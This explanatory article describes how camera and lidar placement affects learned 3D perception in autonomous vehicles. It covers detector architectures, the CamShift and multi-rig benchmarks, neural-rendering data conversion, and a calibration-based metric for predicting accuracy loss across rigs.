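# When a vehicle's sensors differ from those its perception model was trained on

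## What a sensor setup is and how learned perception depends on it

Many cars can now brake for a pedestrian or keep to a lane without help, and a few can do all of the driving. These functions depend on perception software, which turns measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road. Most of this software learns from examples. Engineers record drives, mark the cars and pedestrians in the recordings, and adjust the weights (internal numbers) of a neural network until its output matches the marks.

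A sensor setup, or rig, is the number, type, position, direction and field of view of a vehicle's sensors. The training recordings come from vehicles with particular setups, and the car that later runs the software may have a different one. The survey *Delving into the Devils of Bird's-eye-view Perception* (Li, Sima and colleagues, 2022) lists adapting algorithms to varying sensor configurations as one of the field's four core problems.

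*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used public driving dataset, compares cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting, which helps to tell a van from a bus, but locating objects in three dimensions from images is hard. Lidar locates objects very accurately, but its points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed through the Doppler effect, but its points are even sparser and it locates objects less precisely than lidar. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that changing light degrades cameras and bad weather degrades lidar.

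The two nuScenes cars, both Renault Zoes, for example, have identical rigs of six cameras, one spinning lidar and five radars. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring images overlap by about 15 degrees. The rear camera covers 110 degrees.

Perception usually outputs a list of boxes. For each object, the model predicts a position (x, y, z), a length, width and height, a heading and a category such as "truck". The other common output is a map-like grid seen from above, with a label such as "road" or "vehicle" in each cell. *Multi-camera Bird's Eye View Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Unger, Gosala and colleagues, 2023) describes both outputs.

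### From a point on the road to a pixel

A camera flattens the world according to a fixed rule. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, a study of camera height, start from the standard pinhole model, which in compact form is:

z · [u, v, 1]ᵀ = K [R | t] · [X, Y, Z, 1]ᵀ

On the right, X, Y and Z give the position of a point in the world, in metres. The rotation R and the shift t convert that position into the camera's coordinates. Together they are the extrinsic parameters, which describe where the camera is and which way it points. K holds the intrinsic parameters, which describe the optics, mainly the focal length f, in pixels, and the pixel (u₀, v₀) where the optical axis meets the image. On the left, u and v are the column and row where the point appears, and z is its depth, the distance along the viewing direction. The extra 1s let a single matrix product do both the rotation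 and the shift.

Calibration means measuring K, R and t. The vehicle stores the results in a calibration file. Misalignment is any difference between a sensor's true pose and the stored one.

The equation maps a point in the world to a pixel, but the pixel alone isn't enough to recover the point, because every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. To get from a pixel to a place on the road, the software also needs a value for z, which a single image does not contain. That value has to come from an assumption (such as that the road is flat), from another sensor, or from something the network has learned.

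Lidar avoids that problem because its points are already three-dimensional, but it still needs extrinsic parameters to relate those points to the car. If a lidar turns sideways by one degree and its stored extrinsic parameters are not updated, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition that includes a track on lidar placement, warns that such small extrinsic discrepancies can systematically bias 3D positions. Averaging more measurements will not remove this kind of error.

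### Two places where the setup enters a model

If a level camera with a focal length (f) of 1,000 pixels is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the point where a car 30 metres ahead touches the road appears f × height ÷ distance = 50 pixels below the horizon. If the camera is lowered to 1.0 metre and the car stays where it is, that point appears only about 33 pixels below the horizon.

The sensor setup affects the output explicitly through the calibration file. Software that rearranges the formula to compute distance as f × height ÷ rows below the horizon gets 30 metres if the file contains the new height, but 45 metres if it still contains the old height of 1.5 metres.

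A network can also depend on the sensor setup implicitly, through its weights. If it has trained only on images from a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, it may have learned that a point 33 pixels below the horizon is 45 metres away. If so, it will apply the same rule when the camera is at 1.0 metre, and a correct calibration file will not help unless the network uses it. The estimate is again 45 metres, which is 15 metres too far, but this time the error comes from the weights.

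*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) provides direct evidence that networks learn rules like this. MonoDepth, the depth network it examined, ignored the apparent size of familiar obstacles and relied on their vertical position in the image. The network only partly corrected for changes in the camera's pitch or roll, so its distance estimates shifted.

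Kumar and colleagues derive the direction of the error. Suppose a network estimates distance as a linear function of the image row, ẑ = z_max − β(v − v₀), where ẑ is the estimate, z_max the distance it assigns to the horizon, β a positive constant, v the object's image row and v₀ the horizon's. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object down the image by fΔH/z pixels, so the estimate changes by −βfΔH/z. A higher camera therefore makes objects seem too near, and a lower one makes them seem too far. In simulation, a detector trained at car height had an average depth error of +0.53 metres with the camera 0.70 metres lower, and −0.63 metres with the camera 0.76 metres higher. These errors have the predicted signs but are far smaller than the 15 metres in the example above, presumably because a real network also uses other cues.

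Height is only one of the habits a network can acquire. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, a method for carrying camera models over to new rigs, go through the others:

- **Object size.** Doubling the focal length doubles an object's width and height in the image and so quadruples its area in pixels. A network that takes size as a sign of distance will put the object too close.
- **The look of the ground.** Field of view and camera height fix how near the road begins at the bottom of the image, and how quickly distance grows from one row to the next.
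- **Direction.** A camera that points sideways records different scenes, at different typical depths, from one that points ahead.
- **Overlap.** The network learns to combine neighbouring images that share a certain strip of the scene. Another layout has other strips, or none.

Lidar models also depend on their sensor setup. *The RoboSense Challenge* reports that a new mounting position changes where points are dense or sparse and where the blind spots are. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes severe performance losses when a lidar detector tuned to one setup is used on data from another.

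### How camera models get from images to 3D

Most multi-camera models extract features, numbers that summarise what is visible around each spot in an image, and then place them in space. Many place them on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map-like view from above. Methods differ in how much this placement relies on the calibration file and how much on the model's weights.

**Forward projection** goes from pixels to the map. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) introduced the usual form. For every pixel, the network estimates the probability of each depth from 4 to 45 metres, in one-metre steps. It places the pixel's features at each of these depths along the line of sight, weighted by the probabilities. The calibration values then determine where each point falls on a grid of half-metre cells, and the model sums the features in each cell. The geometry is explicit, but the depth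 estimate is learned and can come to depend on the height and focal length of the training cameras.

**Backward projection** starts from the map. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *BEVFormer* (2022), each grid cell has a query, a set of learned numbers used to collect information for that cell. The software places a column of points above the cell at fixed heights, uses the known camera matrices to compute which pixels those points fall on, and gathers features from around those pixels. This method needs no depth estimate. However, *FB-BEV* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) explains that all points on one line of sight receive the same features, so the model may report several boxes, one behind another, for a single car.

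**Object-query models** can work without the grid. They start from a set of queries that each represent one possible object. *DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) computes a candidate box centre from each query, projects it into the images with the camera matrices, fetches the features found there, and lets the queries exchange information. It repeats these steps to refine the candidates. *PETR* (2022) omits the projection. It uses the camera parameters to encode 3D position, attaches this encoding to the image features, and learns which features each query should use.

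| Family | Direction | Where calibration acts | What the weights must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward projection (Lift, Splat, Shoot; BEVDet) | Pixels to grid | Placing points on the grid | Depth of each pixel |
| Backward projection (BEVFormer) | Grid cells to pixels | Finding the pixels for each cell | Which of the features on a line of sight belong to the cell |
| Object queries with projection (DETR3D) | Candidate objects to pixels | Finding the pixels for each candidate | Where to move each candidate next |
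| Object queries without projection (PETR) | Candidate objects to all features | Position encoding only | The match between candidates and features |

Papers classify these detectors differently. *FB-BEV* puts DETR3D under backward projection because it also projects 3D points into images. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, group it with PETR for a reason related to sensor setups. When they moved simulated cameras between an SUV's positions and a small car's, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and BEVFormer held up best. They assume this is because BEVFormer's grid cells stay fixed, whereas an object query's position shifts in every round through learned updates, which become fitted to the training cameras. They did not test this separately, but it agrees with the division of labour in the table.

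### How a vehicle comes to differ, and whether its file is right

The most common reason for a different sensor setup is a new vehicle design. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) cite vehicle segment, packaging, cost targets and new model generations as reasons why camera placement, field of view and even camera count vary across fleets. Setups can differ even when the hardware is identical, because a camera behind the windscreen of a low car sits lower than the same camera in a van.

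Errors in manufacture or repair can also make a vehicle's sensor setup differ from the one its perception model was trained on. A bracket may sit at a slight angle, or a workshop may replace a windscreen and skip the calibration that should follow. Sensors can move during use as well, if heat warps a mount, vibration loosens it, or someone knocks the bumper in a car park.

The remedy depends on whether the calibration file matches the current setup. In a known change, the setup differs from the training setup but the file records it correctly. Calibrating again doesn't help, because the model already receives the right values. The problem is in its weights, which were learned on the old setup. Useful remedies are to train the model on data from the new setup or on artificial images that imitate it, or to design the model to make better use of the calibration values. The cross-rig gap is the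 accuracy lost when a model trained on one rig runs on another.

In an unknown change, a sensor has moved or was wrong from the start, and the file does not give its actual pose, so the explicit route fails. The image may look ordinary, and the network can recognise a car in it while the software puts the car in the wrong place. A small error in pitch, for instance, shifts the estimated distance. The remedy is to detect the misalignment and limit what the function may do until the pose has been measured again. Training can reduce the effect of the error, and Philion and Fidler report that their model is robust to calibration error, but the values in the file remain wrong.

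A change in sensor design is normally known, but when a knock displaces a camera, the change is unknown until a workshop measures it. The measurement corrects the calibration file, although the camera's new view may still be unfamiliar to the model. Small shifts generally produce familiar views. Philion and Fidler point out that camera parameters vary within both of the datasets they used, and that their model handles this variation because it takes the calibration as an input.

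This distinction also means that a test for one kind of change can miss problems caused by the other. A check that compares the sensors' true alignment with the calibration file will pass a car with a known change, even if its perception model performs badly. Testing a model on new rigs with perfect calibration files gives little information about how it will perform when a camera has slipped.

### How researchers score a detector

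Most experiments on sensor setups report mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model finds objects. In Caesar and colleagues' version, a predicted box is a hit if its centre is within a set distance of a real object of the same class, measured along the ground. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds.

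Each predicted box comes with a confidence score, a number that expresses how sure the model is of the detection. Accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the curve that links the two, leaving out the stretches where either is below 10 percent. The final figure averages this over all object classes C and over four matching distances D, which are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

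mAP = (1 / (|C| · |D|)) · Σ AP(c, d)

A car that the model places 1.5 metres off therefore counts as found at two of the distances and missed at the other two. Older metrics measure how much the predicted and true boxes overlap, which heavily penalises small position errors for pedestrians and bicycles because a small shift leaves no overlap. Matching by centre also separates finding an object from estimating its exact extent, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains.

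Translation error is the average distance in metres between the predicted and true centres of matched objects, and lower is better. For this metric, matching uses the 2-metre limit, so a car placed three metres off is left out of the average. Translation error therefore understates the worst misplacements and needs to be read together with mAP.

Some papers give mAP as a percentage and others as a fraction of 1. A fall from 50 to 40 percent is a loss of 10 percentage points, or 20 percent of the original score, and these two figures are easy to confuse. When the sensor setup has changed in an unknown way, a detection can have a high confidence score but the wrong location.

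### Who drives, and what happens when sensing fails

How much a wrong location matters depends partly on who is driving. With driver assistance, a human drives or supervises throughout, and the software helps with steering, braking or warnings. With automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active. Under UN Regulation 157, according to the copy hosted by the industry portal MarkLines, an active automated lane keeping system must manage all situations, including failures. The driver can override it at any time. The system can also ask the driver to take over, and must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

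A safe state is a condition in which the risk from a fault is acceptable. A driver-assistance function can reach one simply by switching off, provided that the driver is attentive and knows it has switched off. An automated system with nobody ready to take over cannot do this at speed. It needs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which is automatic and usually ends in a controlled stop. The terminology is still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a tracker of vehicle regulations, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the new UN rules.

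## Moving cameras from an SUV to a small car

A carmaker that has trained a detector on recordings from an SUV would like to use it in its small cars too. Road recordings make the resulting loss of accuracy hard to measure, because two cars rarely film the same traffic from the same place at the same moment. A lower score in the small car may only mean that its scenes were harder. Embacher and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, avoided this problem by using a simulator.

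### Two sets of cameras on one vehicle

The CamShift dataset comes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single simulated vehicle carries two sets of six cameras that record every scene at the same time. One set sits where an SUV's cameras would be. The other imitates a small car, with cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear ones 90 cm closer together, and the left and right ones 20 cm closer together. Both sets have the same optics.

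The 150 validation scenes come from two simulated towns that do not appear in the 700 training scenes, so memorising buildings does not help a detector on them.

The team trained six detectors on each set of cameras and tested every one on both sets. Four represent the families described earlier: DETR3D and PETR (object queries), BEVDet (forward projection) and BEVFormer (backward projection). StreamPETR, which is based on PETR, carries object queries from one frame to the next. BEVFormer also uses earlier frames, so the team included BEVFormer-S, a version that does not.

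The calibration was correct throughout, so the move from SUV to small car is a known change.

An SUV-trained detector tested in the small car should be compared with one trained on the small car's own images, because the two views are not equally easy. Even with matching training data, the detectors scored 2.2 to 5.5 points lower on the small car than on the SUV. Embacher and colleagues attribute this to occlusion, since a nearby car hides more of the road from a low camera. Occlusion may not fully explain the gap. In a different simulation by Kumar and colleagues, a detector trained and tested with its camera 0.70 metres below car height scored 71 percent, against 54 percent at car height, and they did not determine why.

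### What the detectors lost

The table lists the mAP of SUV-trained detectors on the small car, then the drop in mAP when detectors trained on the small car ran on the SUV.

| Detector | Trained on small car | Trained on SUV | Loss in points | Relative loss | Opposite direction: points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 36% | 19.6 (38%) |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 66% | 36.6 (78%) |
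| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 67% | 39.2 (68%) |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 30% | 18.6 (42%) |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 14% | 4.4 (7%) |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 17% | 6.1 (10%) |

The average loss across both directions was 19.6 percentage points. StreamPETR lost 35.4 points on the small car, two-thirds of what it could have scored there, while BEVFormer lost 10.3 points, about a sixth.

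The average losses were similar in the two directions (18.5 and 20.8 points). Embacher and colleagues conclude that neither camera position is inherently worse to train on, and that the detectors had overfitted, or adapted too closely, to one setup.

A difference of a point or two between detectors is weak evidence that one is better. The score is an average over seven object classes, all weighted equally. The validation scenes contain roughly 1,800 cars but only about 45 ambulances, so detecting or missing a few ambulances can noticeably change the score.

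The large losses are easier to believe because a change in camera height alone can produce them. Kumar and colleagues lowered the camera of a single-camera detector by 0.70 metres and changed nothing else. Its average precision for cars fell from 53.8 to 9.5 percent when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by at least 70 percent, and from 76.5 to 41.7 percent when the requirement was 50 percent. The detector was still finding many of the cars but putting them at the wrong distance. They showed this by replacing parts of the predicted boxes with the true values, one at a time. Under the 70 percent requirement, correcting the depth raised the score from 9.5 to 34.8 percent, while correcting the sideways position raised it only to 16.0 and correcting the box dimensions only to 10.3.

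### Found, but in the wrong place

CamShift shows the same pattern. On the small car, StreamPETR's translation error was 0.61 metres after training on the small car's images and 1.22 metres after training on the SUV's. Averaged over the six detectors, the error rose by 0.34 metres, or 57 percent.

A displacement caused by the camera's position can matter more to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, than the lost score points. Many of the errors that lower a detection score don't affect the drive, such as a missed parked car on the far side of a junction. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues rated errors on two real-world datasets by the braking, loss of speed or swerving they would cause. Between 65 and 93 percent fell below the thresholds chosen for a critical error.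 A car the detector misses in one frame may also be detected in the next, whereas a displacement tends to repeat from frame to frame, and the planner receives it as an ordinary detection.

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a neighbouring lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If its estimated position is wrong by 0.61 metres sideways, it still appears to be in its own lane. An error of 1.22 metres can make it appear more than a third of a metre inside the camera vehicle's lane, and the planner may brake unnecessarily. With a camera, however, much of the error will be in the estimated distance to the car, and an extra 0.6 metres of that error is less serious when the car is far away than in a queue of traffic.

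The direction of a distance error also matters. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a score that separates safe from unsafe errors and treats overestimating distance as riskier than underestimating it. CamShift's translation errors don't show whether objects were placed too near or too far. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that a lower camera makes objects seem too far away, so an SUV-trained detector in a small car would make the more dangerous kind of error.

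mAP is still a useful guide to driving performance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in CARLA and found that mAP correlated strongly with how well the system drove. The nuScenes detection score, which is half mAP and half measures of box quality, including translation error, predicted driving performance even better. Measures designed around the planner did worse than either. So there is good evidence that position error adds information, but not that it should replace mAP, which already penalises misplaced boxes.

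StreamPETR's translation error of 1.22 metres also leaves out part of the damage, because it covers only objects matched within two metres. mAP averages the scores at four matching limits. If the unfamiliar cameras had only shifted StreamPETR's boxes, and each had stayed within two metres of its object, the scores at the two wider limits would not have changed. Those scores are at least as high as the scores at the narrower limits, so mAP could have fallen by at most half. It fell by two-thirds, so StreamPETR must also have missed objects, placed them more than two metres off, or reported more false ones.

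That figure is close to the worst value the metric can normally take. Points scattered at random over a circle with a two-metre radius lie an average of 1.33 metres from its centre. Under the rules that Caesar and colleagues set, if a detector finds fewer than 10 percent of the objects in a class, the error for that class counts as 1 metre. A class that StreamPETR had almost stopped detecting would therefore have lowered the model's average error.

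### Why BEVFormer held up

Embacher and colleagues credit BEVFormer's explicit geometry and its fixed grid cells, which do not shift during processing as object queries do.

The average losses are consistent with this. They were 7.2 points for the two BEVFormer versions, 15.6 for BEVDet, 18.0 for DETR3D, 32.7 for PETR and 37.3 for StreamPETR. However, DETR3D and the BEVFormers used images of 1600 × 900 pixels and the others used 1408 × 512, so resolution could explain some of the difference.

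Comparing only detectors with the same resolution and no memory of earlier frames removes that problem. At the higher resolution, DETR3D lost 18.0 points and BEVFormer-S lost 6.1. Both project 3D points into the images, but only BEVFormer-S has a fixed grid. At the lower resolution, PETR lost more than twice as much as BEVDet, which also uses a grid. The detector with a grid lost less in both pairs, but there are other differences that could contribute, such as BEVFormer-S gathering features from around each projected point, which should make it more tolerant of small shifts. A cleaner test would take one detector and keep its query positions fixed.

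*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) provides separate evidence for the role of explicit geometry. It tested two models that mark the objects around a car on a map-like grid. Lift, Splat, Shoot has explicit geometry, whereas Cross View Transformers takes the camera parameters as an input and has to learn what they mean, much as PETR does. In CARLA, with a single front camera, changes in pitch and yaw hurt both models badly, but only Lift, Splat, Shoot coped fairly well with changes in height. Cross View Transformers had learned to ignore the camera parameters because they never varied during training.

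The team also trained Cross View Transformers on real recordings, where calibration does vary slightly. This time the model used the parameters, and the result was worse. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true objects as a percentage of the total area they cover. The model's score fell from 17.0 percent with the camera unmoved to 0.3 percent with the camera 0.8 metres higher and the correct new parameters. When the researchers gave it the old, wrong parameters with the same images, the score returned to 17.0 percent.

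So a correct calibration file can hurt performance if the network has only learned to interpret a narrow range of values. This could explain some of PETR's collapse without appealing to moving queries, though nobody has tested PETR this way.

Experts disagree on whether BEVFormer's design is safer. Bader and colleagues suggest that its learned attention can be more sensitive to changes in the camera rig, but they did not include BEVFormer in their tests with many camera layouts. The evidence for its advantage so far comes mainly from CamShift and from an experiment by BEVFormer's developers, who added noise to the camera positions and also found it robust.

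### Converting the training data

If the problem is that the detector wasn't trained on images taken from a small car, one remedy is to train it on such images. Recording and labelling new drives is expensive, so Embacher and colleagues instead converted the SUV recordings to the small car's viewpoint. They used neural rendering, in which a network learns a scene from photographs and produces images of it from other positions.

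The method builds on the neural radiance field, which in its basic form is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To produce a pixel, the software queries the network at points along the camera's line of sight and blends the colours according to density. Training adjusts the network until these pixels match the recorded ones. The software can then render images from positions where there was no camera.

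The conversion has four steps:

1. Train a separate scene model for each recording, using the images from all six SUV cameras. Traffic moves, so the team extended a method designed for driving scenes by Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *NeuRAD*. It uses the labelled 3D boxes to model each road user separately from the background. A rival method that learns this separation without boxes distorted vehicles when the viewpoint changed.
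2. Render the scene from the original SUV camera positions and compare the result with the recorded images. Go on only if the match is good enough.
3. Render the scene from the small car's camera positions. The 3D labels carry over, since the objects themselves have not moved.
4. Train the detector on the rendered images.

Each scene model took about an hour and a half to train, or more than 1,000 hours of computing for all 700 scenes. The team then tested the retrained detectors on ordinary simulator images from the small car's cameras. The next table shows mAP, with translation error in metres in brackets.

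| Detector | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted images | Trained on small-car images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 29.7 (0.89) | 43.1 (0.74) | 46.1 (0.67) |
| PETR | 14.9 (1.25) | 35.1 (0.88) | 43.6 (0.74) |
| StreamPETR | 17.3 (1.22) | 44.8 (0.63) | 52.7 (0.61) |
| BEVDet | 29.4 (1.05) | 29.5 (0.77) | 41.9 (0.62) |
| BEVFormer-S | 48.8 (0.62) | 50.6 (0.54) | 56.6 (0.49) |
| BEVFormer | 50.8 (0.61) | 52.1 (0.53) | 61.1 (0.45) |

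Conversion cut the average mAP loss on the small car from 18.5 points to 7.8. It reduced the extra translation error by an even larger proportion, from 0.34 metres to 0.09. The detectors that had lost the most mAP generally recovered the most, and StreamPETR regained 27.5 points.

BEVDet's mAP rose by only 0.1 points on the small car, probably because flaws in the rendered training images cancelled the benefit of the better viewpoint, although the viewpoint did improve its translation error. In another experiment, the team trained the detectors on images rendered from the SUV's original camera positions and tested them on ordinary SUV images. Five detectors scored between 3.9 and 5.6 points lower than when trained on ordinary images, while BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6. BEVDet scored 38.3 when the test images were also rendered, so it could learn from rendered images but could not apply what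 it had learned to ordinary ones. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explores ways to make detectors less sensitive to such flaws, rather than only improving the images.

Rendering flaws also limit what BEVFormer can gain. The new viewpoint had lowered its score by 10.3 points, and training on rendered images lowers it by about 5 even when the viewpoint stays the same. The choice of detector mattered more than the conversion in this experiment, since BEVFormer trained on unconverted SUV images scored 50.8, while StreamPETR trained on converted ones scored 44.8.

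A mixture of original and converted images might do better. Klinghoffer and colleagues had earlier converted real recordings with a simpler method, which estimates depth from a single image, turns the image into a 3D mesh and views it from the new position. Over six camera changes, average IoU rose from 3.0 to 17.7 percent. Comparing against 3.0 overstates the benefit, because giving the unconverted model its old camera parameters was enough to raise the average to 13.3. The best models used 25 or 50 percent converted images, and converting everything gave a lower score, most likely because of rendering flaws. Kuang and colleagues' CoIn3D extends the mixing by rendering many different camera setups during training instead of aiming at one target car.

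### From the simulator to the road

CamShift can isolate the effect of camera position because its camera poses and 3D labels come from a simulator and are exact. On the road, both contain errors, and the rendering method depends on both. Embacher and colleagues leave real recordings, bad weather and fisheye cameras to future work. The losses could therefore differ considerably in a production car, but the large gap between StreamPETR and BEVFormer is more likely to persist.

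Real scenes are also a harder test of the rendering. Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues (2026), in *MV2*, filmed the same traffic from a car, a scooter and a drone to compare rendered views with real images taken from those positions. Quality fell steadily as the new viewpoint moved away from the recorded one. Lowering a camera by half a metre is a small change compared with these, but converting from a car to a lorry would be a much larger one.

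Finally, both sets of cameras in CamShift sit on the same simulated vehicle. A real small car also differs from an SUV in its bonnet, its windscreen glass and how it pitches under braking, and the 19.6 points don't include the effects of these differences.

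## Fourteen camera layouts and a measure of the distance between them

CamShift compares only two camera layouts, but a large carmaker may have dozens. Testing a detector on all of them means recording and labelling drives with every vehicle, so it would help to know in advance which layouts are likely to reduce its performance. In June 2026, Bader and colleagues at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published a larger benchmark and used it to look for a way to predict the performance loss from calibration files alone.

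### The same drives filmed fourteen ways

The benchmark, Plentiful CARLA Camera Rigs, renders identical simulated scenes under 14 camera layouts, ranging from a sports car's to a heavy truck's. Nine of them, R1 to R9, differ from one another in several ways. The other five are copies of R1 with one change each: the cameras' rotation, their position, their field of view, or their number, which is reduced to six in one layout and increased to ten in another. The calibration files are always correct, so the change from one layout to another is always known.

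The team trained four detectors on camera images only: BEVDet, PETR, BEVFusion and Fast-BEV. BEVDet and PETR also appear in CamShift. BEVFusion normally combines cameras with lidar, and its camera half uses forward projection with a learned depth estimate, as BEVDet does. Fast-BEV projects image features into a 3D grid and uses several frames at once.

They measured the loss as a share of the detector's score on its own layout:

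relative loss = (mAP on training layout − mAP on new layout) ÷ mAP on training layout

The CamShift losses given earlier are measured against a detector trained on the new layout. Bader and colleagues use a different reference, so their losses also include any difference in difficulty between the two views. The choice matters little in CamShift, where PETR's loss on the small car is 68 percent by Bader and colleagues' formula and 66 percent by CamShift's.

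BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view was unlike anything in training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had reported the same failure in *UniDrive*, after an earlier CARLA test of camera-only BEVFusion. The model was trained with six 80-degree cameras and scored 66.7 percent on that layout, but only 1.8 percent with six 60-degree cameras.

A detector could find every distant car in that test and still score near zero if it got their distances wrong. The images were 1,600 pixels wide, so narrowing the horizontal view from 80 to 60 degrees raises the focal length from about 950 to about 1,390 pixels and makes everything look 45 percent larger. A network that estimates distance from apparent size would place a car 30 metres away at about 21 metres. That error of nine metres exceeds the largest matching distance in nuScenes-style scoring, which is four metres,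 so the detection would not count as a match.

Fast-BEV was the exception. It may depend less on the training cameras' focal length because it has no learned depth estimate of the kind BEVDet and BEVFusion use, but it also started with the lowest score, which left less room for a drop. Fast-BEV and PETR both still had large drops in tests involving R6 and R9, two of the more complex layouts.

### Variety within a layout, and training on several

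Bader and colleagues give each layout a Rig Variance, a number that measures how much the cameras on one vehicle differ from each other. With the weights they fitted for BEVDet, it ranges from 1.28 for R7 to 1.98 for R9. They report that layouts with higher values are generally harder to transfer to.

Rig Variance doesn't capture changes that affect all cameras equally. For example, R1 and its copy with a different field of view both have a value of 1.46.

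Varied layouts may be more useful for training than for testing. BEVDet and BEVFusion lost less performance on unseen layouts when trained on one of R6 to R9, which Bader and colleagues describe as the higher-variance layouts. However, R7 has the lowest variance of the nine and R5 has nearly the highest, so something other than variance may explain the benefit.

The team also added variety more directly, by training BEVFusion on a mixture of R1 to R6. They used different drives from each layout and kept the total equal to one layout's dataset. They then tested it on R7, R8 and R9, this time against detectors trained on those layouts, and it scored 38, 71 and 48 percent lower. On average, the mixture transferred better than a single layout and its results varied less, but the best single layouts transferred better than the mixture.

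This is a fair test of layout variety, because the mixed detector was trained on no more data than the others. It is weaker evidence of what a carmaker would gain in practice. A company with six vehicle types would probably use all the recordings from all six, but in this experiment each layout supplied only a fraction of a normal dataset. The experiment covers only one detector and one mixture.

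### From two calibration files to one number

Rig Contrastive Distance measures how much two camera layouts differ. It needs only their calibration data, so a carmaker could calculate it before building the second vehicle. The calculation has five steps.

**1. Compare individual cameras.** For a camera a on the first vehicle and a camera b on the second, the cost of pairing them is

c(a, b) = λ_t · T + λ_r · R + λ_f · F

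T is the distance between the two mounting positions, R the difference in rotation, and F the difference in field of view and overlap. The three λ values set how much weight each term gets.

**2. The software pairs the cameras** so that the total mismatch is as low as possible. With six cameras on each vehicle, there are 720 ways to do this. Pairing the most similar cameras first can lead to a higher total. Suppose camera A has a mismatch of 0.2 with C and 0.6 with D, while B has a mismatch of 0.3 with C and 1.5 with D. Pairing A with C first leaves B with D, for a total of 1.7, whereas pairing A with D and B with C gives a total of 0.9.

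**3. Penalty for unpaired cameras.** If one vehicle has eight cameras and the other six, a separate penalty, P, accounts for the two left unpaired.

**4. Combine the two parts.** The distance is a weighted sum of the average cost of the matched pairs and the penalty:

distance = α · (average c) + (1 − α) · P

When α is 1, the number of cameras has no effect.

**5. Convert the distance into a loss.** Multiplying by a scale factor K gives the predicted relative loss:

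predicted loss = K · distance

The team fitted α, K and the weights separately for each detector, using the losses they had measured between R1 and its five copies. For BEVDet they obtained λ_t = 2.427, λ_r = 0.346, λ_f = 0.227, α = 0.679 and K = 0.232.

Suppose every camera moves 0.5 metres and nothing else changes. The term for each pair is then 2.427 × 0.5 = 1.21, and P is zero because the number of cameras is the same. The distance is 0.679 × 1.21 = 0.82, and the predicted loss is 0.232 × 0.82 = 0.19, or 19 percent. For the same move, the predicted loss is 14 percent for BEVFusion and 32 percent for PETR.

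These figures assume that T is in metres. CARLA's documentation page *Coordinates and transformations* supports that assumption, since the simulator's programming interface uses metres for all distances and degrees for all angles.

### A ranking, not a guarantee

Bader and colleagues tested the measure on R2 through R8, which they had not used to fit it. They ranked the switches between layouts by predicted loss and again by measured loss, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

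The table gives each detector's average mAP on its own layout and the correlations on the unseen layouts. For the joint fit, the team calibrated the measure on all four detectors together. The last two columns show the correlation after the team removed one term from the formula.

| Detector | mAP on own layout | Separate fit | Joint fit | Without position | Without field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
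| BEVDet | 0.155 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| BEVFusion | 0.163 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| PETR | 0.149 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The separate fit works well for three detectors, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. These are high for a formula that uses no image data, although a correlation of 0.72 still leaves about half of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The 95 percent confidence interval for BEVDet runs from 0.62 to 0.79.

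A good rank correlation doesn't show that the predicted losses are the right size. Doubling every prediction would leave the order, and therefore the correlation, unchanged. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that predicting absolute mAP remains difficult and somewhat unstable. The formula also has no upper limit, and for PETR it predicts a loss of more than 100 percent once every camera moves by 1.6 metres.

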